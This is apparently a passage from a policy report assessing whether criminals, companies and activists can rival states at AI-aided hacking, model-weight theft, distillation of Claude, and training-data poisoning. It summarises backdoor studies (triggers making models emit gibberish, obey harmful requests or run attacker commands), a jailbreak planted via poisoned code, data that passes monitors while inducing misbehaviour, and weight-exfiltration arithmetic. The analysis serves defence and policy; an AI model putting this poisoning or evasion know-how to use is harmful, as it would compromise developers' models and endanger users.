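This is reasonable evidence that counting techniques is a poor way to find the most dangerous users of Claude. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the study compared breadth with risk and had no matching sample of attackers from before AI. The study also does not give separate results for criminals and states, so it cannot show whether the two are equally capable.

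### How reliable the company reports are

The companies that publish most of this evidence sell AI or security services, so alarming findings can help their business. An AI company also sees only the misuse of its own models. People began to argue publicly about these problems in November 2025, when Anthropic reported the Chinese state campaign.

CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders can search for in their networks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders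 could already detect them.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with ordinary tools. This is the more important objection here, because without that information nobody outside Anthropic can check how much AI helped the attackers.

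Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accusing the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta was giving away the weights of its own models at the time, so it also had an interest in the argument.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, and said that building the software around Claude was the hardest part and required a lot of human work. A team of ten fits OC3 rather than OC4, so a criminal who matches this state campaign has not necessarily shown a capability that only states have.

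Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of the criticism. It includes indicators for several cases and names some of the malware and public tools involved. It also cites a July Microsoft report on the hotel Wi-Fi method the Russia-linked hackers used, which gives readers a second source. But Anthropic still does not show how the same attackers would have done with ordinary tools, so Easterly's objection mostly stands.

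Every public count misses state operations that stay hidden. Charrier and colleagues could include only zero-days that somebody had detected and disclosed, and could not attribute 48 of the 90. They think their figure of 14 for edge devices, which Chinese espionage groups favour, is probably too low. Successful espionage is also more likely than extortion to go unnoticed, because an extortion gang eventually has to contact its victim. Published cases therefore probably include more of the criminals' best work than of the states', which makes the two look closer in capability than they are.

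### Placing the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates on RAND's scale

Whether a campaign shows equal capability depends on what one measures, even when the campaign is well documented. The table compares Anthropic's account of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates with RAND's criteria. The levels are approximate because Anthropic did not collect its evidence for this comparison.

| Criterion | What Anthropic reported | Closest level |
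|---|---|---|
| People | Affiliates who seemed to work separately; no headcount | OC2 for one affiliate, perhaps OC3 for the collective |
| Time | Hours to a day and a half for the main thefts; three weeks of attacks using one stolen AI key | OC1 to OC2 |
| Money | No budget; one operator used ten cloud machines, and victims paid for some of the AI | Unknown, plausibly OC2 |
| Infrastructure | Automated searches for exposed keys, several routes for moving stolen data, and systems for storing and selling it | OC3 |
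| Access at the start | No long-held access, but a large supply of working stolen credentials | OC3 or slightly above |
| State resources | None | Below OC4 |

A company would rank the affiliates at OC2 or lower by time or staff, but at OC3 by infrastructure. Money is a particularly poor guide to their level. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. Those payments alone would cover most of an OC2 budget.

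The scale also has no separate category for AI labour. Counting the agents as staff might put some of the thefts above OC3 on headcount, but Anthropic does not say how many agents ran or how many hours of human work they replaced. OC3 is the best overall fit. The case supports treating some lone criminals as if they were syndicates, but not moving criminals in general to OC4.

### Evidence that would settle the question

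A controlled trial would be the most direct test. Researchers could have small teams with AI and larger expert teams without it attack copies of the same realistic network while human defenders try to catch them. The trial would need to last for months because the dispute is about staying hidden, not speed. It would show what AI adds to a small team's skill, though it could not reproduce a state's spies or its long-held access.

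Incident-response firms could help sooner by reporting how long criminals stay undetected, with separate figures for cases where the criminals revealed themselves. AI companies could publish failed attacks alongside successful ones, so outsiders could calculate success rates for similar targets. To confirm individual campaigns, security specialists usually look for technical indicators, statements from victims, support from government agencies and checks by independent researchers, among other evidence, according to SC Media.

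It would also be much harder to argue that states remain well ahead if investigators thoroughly documented even one case in which a gang without government help spent a year undetected inside a well-defended company, using zero-days it had discovered itself. If no such case appeared over several years while AI kept improving, the states' lead would look more secure, although a gang that hid well enough might not appear in the record.

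## Can non-state groups steal model weights?

There is no public evidence that a gang or an activist has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. Some criminals could probably carry out parts of such a theft, but they would struggle to copy terabytes unnoticed, and the stolen model would soon lose much of its value. A large technology company could make better use of a stolen model than criminals could. Anthropic and the US government accuse several Chinese AI companies of getting similar benefits without a break-in, by training their models on the answers of American models.

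### What a theft needs

An attacker must first reach a machine where the developer stores or runs the weights. The developer cannot keep the weights offline because, as RAND pointed out in 2024, customers expect a commercial model to be available online at all times. But most staff and software only need to send requests to the model and receive its answers, so the developer can put the weights behind an interface that does not let users copy them.

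The attacker must then move a very large file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model with downloadable weights, has 3 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 3 terabytes, which would take just under seven hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing data from those machines to a hundredth of that speed, it would take about four weeks.

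The size of model weights gives little protection against theft unless the developer monitors or limits outgoing data, although RAND expected it to make theft easier to notice or prevent. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, so some criminals can already move files on this scale. A strict limit on outgoing data would force them to stay hidden for weeks, and according to the public record, staying hidden that long is the ability in which criminals are furthest behind states.

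Running the model also takes hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need about 38 of them just to hold a 3-terabyte model. At an illustrative $3 an hour per chip, renting them for a year would cost about $1 million, which is the whole budget of an OC3 operation. A thief could spend less by renting them for a shorter time, compressing the model or using a hacked cloud account. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights work together, though RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

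### How RAND rated the routes

RAND thought only OC4 or OC5 attackers could use eight of the 38 routes. An OC3 syndicate or insider therefore had a realistic chance on at most 30 of them against a company with only basic (SL1) defences. The table shows how much the experts agreed about each class of route.

| Class of route | Number of routes | Experts' views on feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | 4 | Little disagreement |
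| Existing login details | 4 | Little disagreement |
| Weaknesses in the access control system | 4 | Little disagreement |
| Ways around the main defences, such as less secure copies | 3 | Little disagreement |
| Routes specific to AI systems, including distillation | 5 | Agreement that feasibility was very uncertain |
| Isolated networks, eavesdropping and similar | 3 | Wide disagreement |
| Physical access | 7 | Wide disagreement |
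| Suppliers | 3 | Wide disagreement |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Wide disagreement |

The first four classes contain 15 of the routes, all of them ordinary hacking. The experts' judgements about gangs were probably most reliable for these routes. But agentic attack frameworks also help most with these routes, and the experts gave their scores before criminals had such tools, so an OC3 group in 2026 may deserve higher scores on some of them.

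Direct access to a large supply of zero-days, which people usually associate with states, was one of the routes the experts disagreed about most. If the Changsha group's possible zero-days were real and other small teams can find as many, states have already lost some of this advantage.

Even so, the scores do not show that an OC3 group could steal weights from a leading developer. Each score covers a single step, and a full theft might need several successes in a row. Leading developers also presumably have better defences than the average technology company the experts had in mind.

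### Leaks so far

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked by 2024 and could not be recalled. In early March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA for anyone to download, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

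Neither leak seems to have required hacking. Each company had given copies to outsiders, one of whom apparently passed a copy on. The leaks are good evidence that a single person can release a model when many people hold it, but we can infer little from them about whether a gang could take weights that a developer keeps on its own guarded machines.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights was publicly known as of early December 2026. The attacker who tried to find an unreleased Claude model did not get it. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that spies have not succeeded, since they would want to keep a theft secret. It is somewhat stronger evidence that extortionists have not, since they have to tell the victim and usually threaten to publicize the theft, though a developer might pay and keep quiet.

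Gangs have stolen other valuable property from technology companies. In 2022 Lapsus$ took source code from Microsoft, which RAND lists among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. But source code is much smaller than a set of model weights, and many more employees need to read it.

### What a criminal would gain

Extortion is probably the most attractive option for a gang, because it needs no AI hardware and no buyer. The gang only has to prove it has the weights and threaten to publish them. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates already make money from stolen customer data this way. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model might be tempted to pay, especially if it thought the model would be dangerous without safeguards. But it could never be sure that the gang had deleted every copy.

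A thief could also sell the weights to a government or a rival company. Peter Williams sold at least eight stolen exploits to a broker for up to $4 million. Weights may be harder to sell than exploits, because few buyers can run a model of this size, and those who can will know how quickly it goes out of date.

Many AI safety researchers worry most that thieves would run the model without safeguards, but this seems a poor reason for a criminal to attempt the theft. The lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys and paid nothing for the AI. Lawful access is cheap too. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At that price, an OC1 amateur, whose budget RAND puts at up to $1,000, could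 buy up to 100 million output tokens.

Criminals can also download the weights of nearly equivalent models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

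Raschka's dates also suggest how quickly stolen weights lose value. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1's score, came out 64 days after Fable 5.1 did. A thief who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had only about nine weeks to find a buyer before anyone could download a model with the same score.

Other measures make the theft look more worthwhile. Epoch AI likened its four-month average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which a user might well notice. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models were about four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, sometimes by accident, so the private tests may be more accurate. Open models seem to lag by about half a year in cyber ability, which interests criminals most.

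An unreleased model would keep its lead for longer. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which the index does not include. A thief who wanted an ability that isn't for sale would target one of these. But far fewer people and machines need access to an unreleased model, so it should be easier to guard.

These motives make weight theft plausible, but it is not an obvious choice for most gangs, which can make money sooner by stealing something that an ordinary company guards less carefully. A thief who wants fame, or wants to embarrass an AI company, might be less deterred by the slower payoff and tighter security.

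### Copying abilities through distillation

A company can distil a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems, but the copy gains only some of the original's abilities. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because its study covers imitating weights as well as stealing them.

AI developers routinely use distillation, often to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when somebody runs a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without permission. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed such campaigns against Claude to seven labs based in China.

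| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | No total given; bought transcripts from data vendors | Not stated |
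| MiniMax | No total given; ran a resale service through a shell company | Not stated |

The campaigns covered different periods, so their totals are not directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate if Moonshot was active throughout its three months. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak it made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. An automated coding tool might send that many, which helps explain why Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

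The labs reached Claude mainly through resellers that opened accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. They particularly wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic tries to withhold because it is valuable training material. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used what it collected to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

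These numbers have grown quickly. In February, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September total for Alibaba was five times larger and covered an overlapping period. Either Alibaba's use rose sharply that summer or Anthropic later identified more of it.

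How much a lab gains from distillation is uncertain. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that foreign copiers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Stealing the weights would give a thief the whole model. But Anthropic found that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities, including in hacking and biology, even when the exchanges used for training contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not transfer with those abilities.

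Zhipu's campaign was more directly connected to hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic reports that they gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to another American company's leading model, using an older Claude model mostly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 later turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits. Nobody has shown how much of that ability came from distillation, but once a company has copied a closed model's abilities, a criminal may be able to download some of them.

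The US government supports the main accusation. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and describe distillation as the core of the companies' AI development strategy. The advisory strengthens Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies.

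China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article from the state-run Global Times, a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. Anthropic also accepts that the technique is legitimate, but it objects to the false accounts, the stolen credentials and the breach of its terms, which a general defence of distillation does not address.

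The accused companies do not appear to have published a detailed reply. After the June accusation became public, Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times before the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals, which is a reason to want outside checks on its figures but does not make them wrong.

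### Companies as attackers

Large companies don't fit well into threat models that divide attackers into criminals and states. RAND places industrial spies at OC3, with ten people and up to $1 million. A company of Alibaba's size could spend far more on a project it cared about, and it has the chips to run a stolen model and the researchers to study it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make a model. A rival AI company could therefore gain more from stealing one than almost any criminal gang could.

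The US agencies think the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, so on this evidence the companies still count as non-state groups. Anthropic's report also contains evidence against close state control. Moonshot passed customer requests to Claude, including surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, and DeepSeek relayed work on a Chinese police system. A government running these campaigns is unlikely to have wanted to send such material to an American company.

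Existing plans partly account for companies. Anthropic's current policy defines one class of attacker by money and training, which could include a company's research team, and the draft SL5 standard covers distillation. But a developer that reads "non-state" as "criminal gang" will underestimate the money, hardware and patience of a corporate rival. RAND's scale has no clear place for an attacker with thousands of skilled staff but no spies and no power to intercept communications.

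Nothing public suggests that any of the accused companies tried to break into a developer to steal its weights. An established company could lose foreign customers, property and contracts if investigators caught it, and it has less need to take that risk while distillation works. Lawfare doubted that the plans the US government announced in April would worry the Chinese labs much.

Better defences against distillation could give rivals more reason to steal model weights. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, blocks suspicious requests and can require users to prove their identity. If measures like these succeed, rivals will find it harder to learn from a model's answers. Developers would be wise to protect their weights better at the same time.

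### Know-how

A company could catch up with a rival by learning the algorithmic insights behind the rival's model, without obtaining the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a company that learned two years' worth of a rival's insights at once could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power.

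Insights are also much harder to contain than weights. They exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, so somebody can give one away in a conference talk or a chat with a friend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack routes, and their experts rated those involving people and careless procedures highly feasible even for amateurs.

Employees can also take know-how deliberately. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company can benefit from such theft without having its own hackers.

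A gang could obtain an insight fairly easily but would have little direct use for it, because turning it into a leading model takes a great deal of computing power. It would have to sell the insight to someone with that computing power. Extortion would also work less well than with weights, because it is hard to demand a ransom for a secret that several people already know. States and companies remain the most likely users of a stolen insight, though almost anyone could steal one.

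The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. They think a company could protect its insights against OC3 attackers and still look like a normal company. Protection against OC4 or OC5 attackers might mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations and vetting them to government standards, which would slow research and could drive people away. A developer may therefore reasonably guard its weights against states while accepting weaker protection for its insights.

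### What would settle the question

A confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a gang without government help would prove that non-state groups can do it. If the gang copied the weights from a poorly protected server, the theft would be another case of weak defences. It would matter more if the weights came from a system that outside inspectors had judged to meet SL3, because that would mean SL3 no longer stops the attackers it is meant for.

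Developers could test their defenses before a theft occurs by hiring a team of about ten people, with AI agents and the budget of an OC3 operation, to attack a copy of their weight storage containing a worthless file of the same size as the weights. The most useful result would be how much of the file the team copied before anyone stopped them. An independent assessor could publish that figure without revealing how the team got in. RAND could also ask its experts to rescore the 38 routes for attackers with current AI tools.

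Investigators could tell whether a company had stolen a model or distilled it by comparing the weights with the original's. A distilled model has its own weights, while a stolen model's would be identical to the original's, or closely resemble them if the thief had trained it a little further. A rival that published a stolen model's weights would therefore run a large risk of being caught, but one that kept them on its own servers could avoid the comparison.

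## Can non-state groups poison training data?

Anyone who can publish on the web may be able to add to a model's training data, so poisoning has probably never required a state's resources. Developers train their models on trillions of tokens of web pages and public code, and pay contractors to write or grade more examples. Researchers have repeatedly used poisoned data to plant simple behaviours in small models, and one person appears to have done the same to a well-known commercial model. But nobody has publicly shown that an outsider can change a leading model in a way that lasts, stays hidden and is useful to the attacker.

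Someone can poison public training data without breaking into anything, whereas stealing model weights requires breaking in, staying unnoticed and copying out terabytes. A stock of zero-days or the power to intercept communications therefore gives a state little advantage over an activist with a website when it comes to poisoning public data.

### Publishers, suppliers and insiders

An outside group that wants to poison training data can publish material on the web and hope that a developer collects it. This mainly affects pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls such attacks "spray and pray" because the group cannot control whether the material gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. The group may also have to wait months for the next model,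 and can test that model only after its release.

Suppliers provide data that the developer has asked for. They include companies that sell datasets, contractors who write model answers and workers who grade a model's replies. Much of this data goes into post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining ones, so one supplier may provide a large share. A gang could tamper with this data by taking on the work, bribing someone who does it or breaking into a contractor's systems. AI companies that copy a rival's model by buying transcripts of its answers also depend on suppliers. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors. If so, SenseTime had to trust that the vendors hadn't altered them.

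An insider at the developer can study the filters and write data that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, because they know strangers try to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. An employee acting alone out of anger is a non-state attacker with access that a gang would struggle to buy.

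### How much poison an attack needs

For years, researchers studied the effects of poisoned data without asking how an attacker would get it into a real training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated what this would cost. For $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the most that RAND's scale allots to an amateur, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten datasets, and at least 0.79% in the most exposed one.

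Carlini and colleagues' $60 estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It supports the view that almost anyone can poison training data, because it assumes a "relatively unskilled" attacker with no inside knowledge. But they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind, and after they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added checks against altered files. An attacker who spent the $60 would also only control some of the data, which does not necessarily change a model.

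*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model tested. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models for the study, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. One hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Most earlier studies had assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the safest, because even a small percentage of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

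This result makes poisoning look much easier for a small group, since one person could write 250 documents. But the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. That is a nuisance, but it is hard to see how a criminal would make money from it. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training, and they warn that more complex behaviours may need more documents. Their largest model was also more than 200 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

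Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor more useful to an attacker, which made a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They planted it through fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker would normally have to be a supplier or an insider to do this, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied how practical it is to get such access less than how practical it is to poison the web.

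Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 poisoned examples, and it never showed the planted behaviour, answering in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, and never without it. In a second model, with 4 billion parameters, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

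The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples does not learn whether the odd behaviour goes with the trigger or with the task in general. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, teach it the difference. The effect was weaker for a more harmful behaviour. In an experiment with examples of a model cheating on tasks, the rate of harmful or hostile answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

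The finding matters most for data from suppliers. A cautious developer might test a new supplier's data by training a small model on it, see nothing wrong and mix the data with its own. In these experiments, the poisoned data would have passed that test, and mixing it with clean data would have created the backdoor. But Clarke and colleagues needed thousands of poisoned examples for the German result, and adding unrelated training data weakened the effect. They used only small models, and one of them learned the behaviour from a large enough set of poisoned data alone, so the backdoor does not always require clean data.

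### Filters and later training

Poison from an outside publisher has to get through the developer's filters before it can affect anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text that strangers post in the comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments.
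- 71.9% of the comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. That is a lot of work by hand but feasible with software, so the number of pages alone would not rule out a small group. The attacker's real odds are probably worse, because Graf and colleagues simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, and moderators and spam filters therefore had no chance to remove them. The estimate also seems to count every page with comments as open to the attacker, although some sites let only registered users post.

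Some developers also have an AI model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison, such as gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. A developer's ordinary processing may therefore stop crude poisoning more reliably than propaganda.

Any poison that gets through must then survive post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested this for chatbots, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested it for agents that run commands on a user's computer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduced the poison during fine-tuning, before further training on people's preferences between answers. The table compares their results with those of Graf and colleagues, who also tested how comments affected models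 they trained themselves.

| Study | Parameters | Planted behaviour | Poisoned share of the data | After later training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Gibberish, revealing private prompts, or bias and false beliefs | 0.1% | All three persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Obeying harmful requests | 0.1% | Did not persist |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running an attacker's command | 0.1% | Worked on 92.7% of prompts with an everyday trigger, 10.5% with an unusual one |
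| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Same, with the unusual trigger | 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | Worked on 1.4% of prompts |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Preferring one company to its rival | 0.001% to 0.1% | About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, under 15% in one with 709 million |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Up to 8 billion | Obeying harmful requests | 0.5% of fine-tuning examples | Deactivated |

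The 92.7% success rate is the most worrying result, because an attacker could sell the ability to run commands on strangers' computers. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any try worked, so the chance on a single try was lower. Still, the backdoor was well hidden, since the poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

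The attack nearly disappeared with 2,500 documents, though this result comes from a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to make a model produce gibberish. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for a backdoor useful to a criminal.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training data in this experiment took 100 million tokens, which a model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices could write for about $1,000. AI therefore helps a lone attacker a lot in producing the text, but much less in getting a developer to train on it.

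The studies differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the everyday trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. Perhaps a backdoor lasts because clean training rarely includes its trigger, while ordinary conversations can correct a general preference. But Zhang and colleagues planted preferences that persisted, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

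In both studies where later training removed the behaviour, that behaviour was obeying harmful requests, which post-training specifically teaches a model not to do. Developers probably have less protection against behaviours that their post-training doesn't address. They also can't rely on screening alone, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a monitor and still make a model behave badly.

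### What real campaigns have achieved

Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text then let users get past R1's safeguards. This is the best-known case of an outsider poisoning a widely used model. If the account is right, one person without privileged access changed the behaviour of one of the leading models of the time.

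Pliny co-wrote the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite, and only DeepSeek could check that the planted text was the cause, by retraining R1 without it. The practical gain was also small, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights and anyone who wanted a version without safeguards could already make one.

Campaigns linked to Russia are much larger, but the published evidence mostly concerns web search. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a false article can appear in a reply soon after publication, without any training on it. The effect can end as soon as the search system stops returning the article, whereas a falsehood learned in training would remain until the developer corrected or replaced the model.

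The Pravda network, based in Moscow, fills the web with pro-Kremlin stories. The Czech blog post *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In early 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit covered models such as GPT-4o, which developers have since replaced. The network's stories reach chatbots through both search engines and the crawlers that collect web pages, and the 33% figure does not separate what the models had learned in training from what they had just looked up.

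Demos, a British think tank, tested more recent systems on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that, of 3,000 answers from five AI models, about one in six supported or strengthened the organisation's claims, another 31% used them without naming the source, and only 52% clearly rejected them. Demos was particularly concerned about false material on sites that chatbots treat as trustworthy when they search the web, so its study is better evidence of weaknesses in chatbots' web search than of poisoned training data.

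Activists have managed something similar with far less money. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers stated that Donald Trump and J. D. Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes this partly to the AI connecting unrelated sources and partly to a Reddit community that invents stories for AI systems to repeat. The community began in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Again, the false story appeared in search answers, but nobody has shown that a model learned it.

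Another group wants to damage the models themselves. Its project, Poison Fountain, started in January 2026 and asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, points out that developers may be able to filter out the code, and no public evidence shows that it has harmed a model. According to a source who spoke to The Register, the project's members work for major American AI companies. If that is true, some people who want to sabotage models work at the companies that build them and may not need to rely on crawlers.

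States have no clear lead over activists in demonstrated effects. The Russian campaigns reached more chatbots on more subjects, but the best evidence of a change made through training comes from Pliny, who worked alone. The lack of a clear lead may be partly because a state that had secretly poisoned a model would not disclose it.

### Who would want to do it

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attack a model's integrity. They rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely to try, but expect terrorists to succeed less often. They leave criminal gangs off their list of main threats because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. This seems right for most gangs, which would also have to wait for a developer's next model before poisoned data could take effect.

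Companies may have a stronger motive than the ranking suggests. One behaviour that Zhang and colleagues planted, a preference for one brand over another, persisted through post-training. A manufacturer could profit if a popular assistant recommended its printers slightly too often. Banerjee and Aarne think political bias is fairly easy to detect because evaluators can repeatedly ask a model about sensitive subjects, but few evaluators are likely to test this way for a bias towards one brand of printer.

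### What remains hard

An outside publisher would still struggle to give a particular leading model a particular hidden behaviour. The publisher does not know how the developer filters data or post-trains the model, and cannot easily rehearse the attack. Training a leading model for practice would cost far more than a criminal syndicate could spend, and more than the budget RAND assigns to an ordinary state operation. A supplier can rehearse much more cheaply by fine-tuning a downloaded model, so a non-state group that wants a lasting change has good reason to try to become a supplier.

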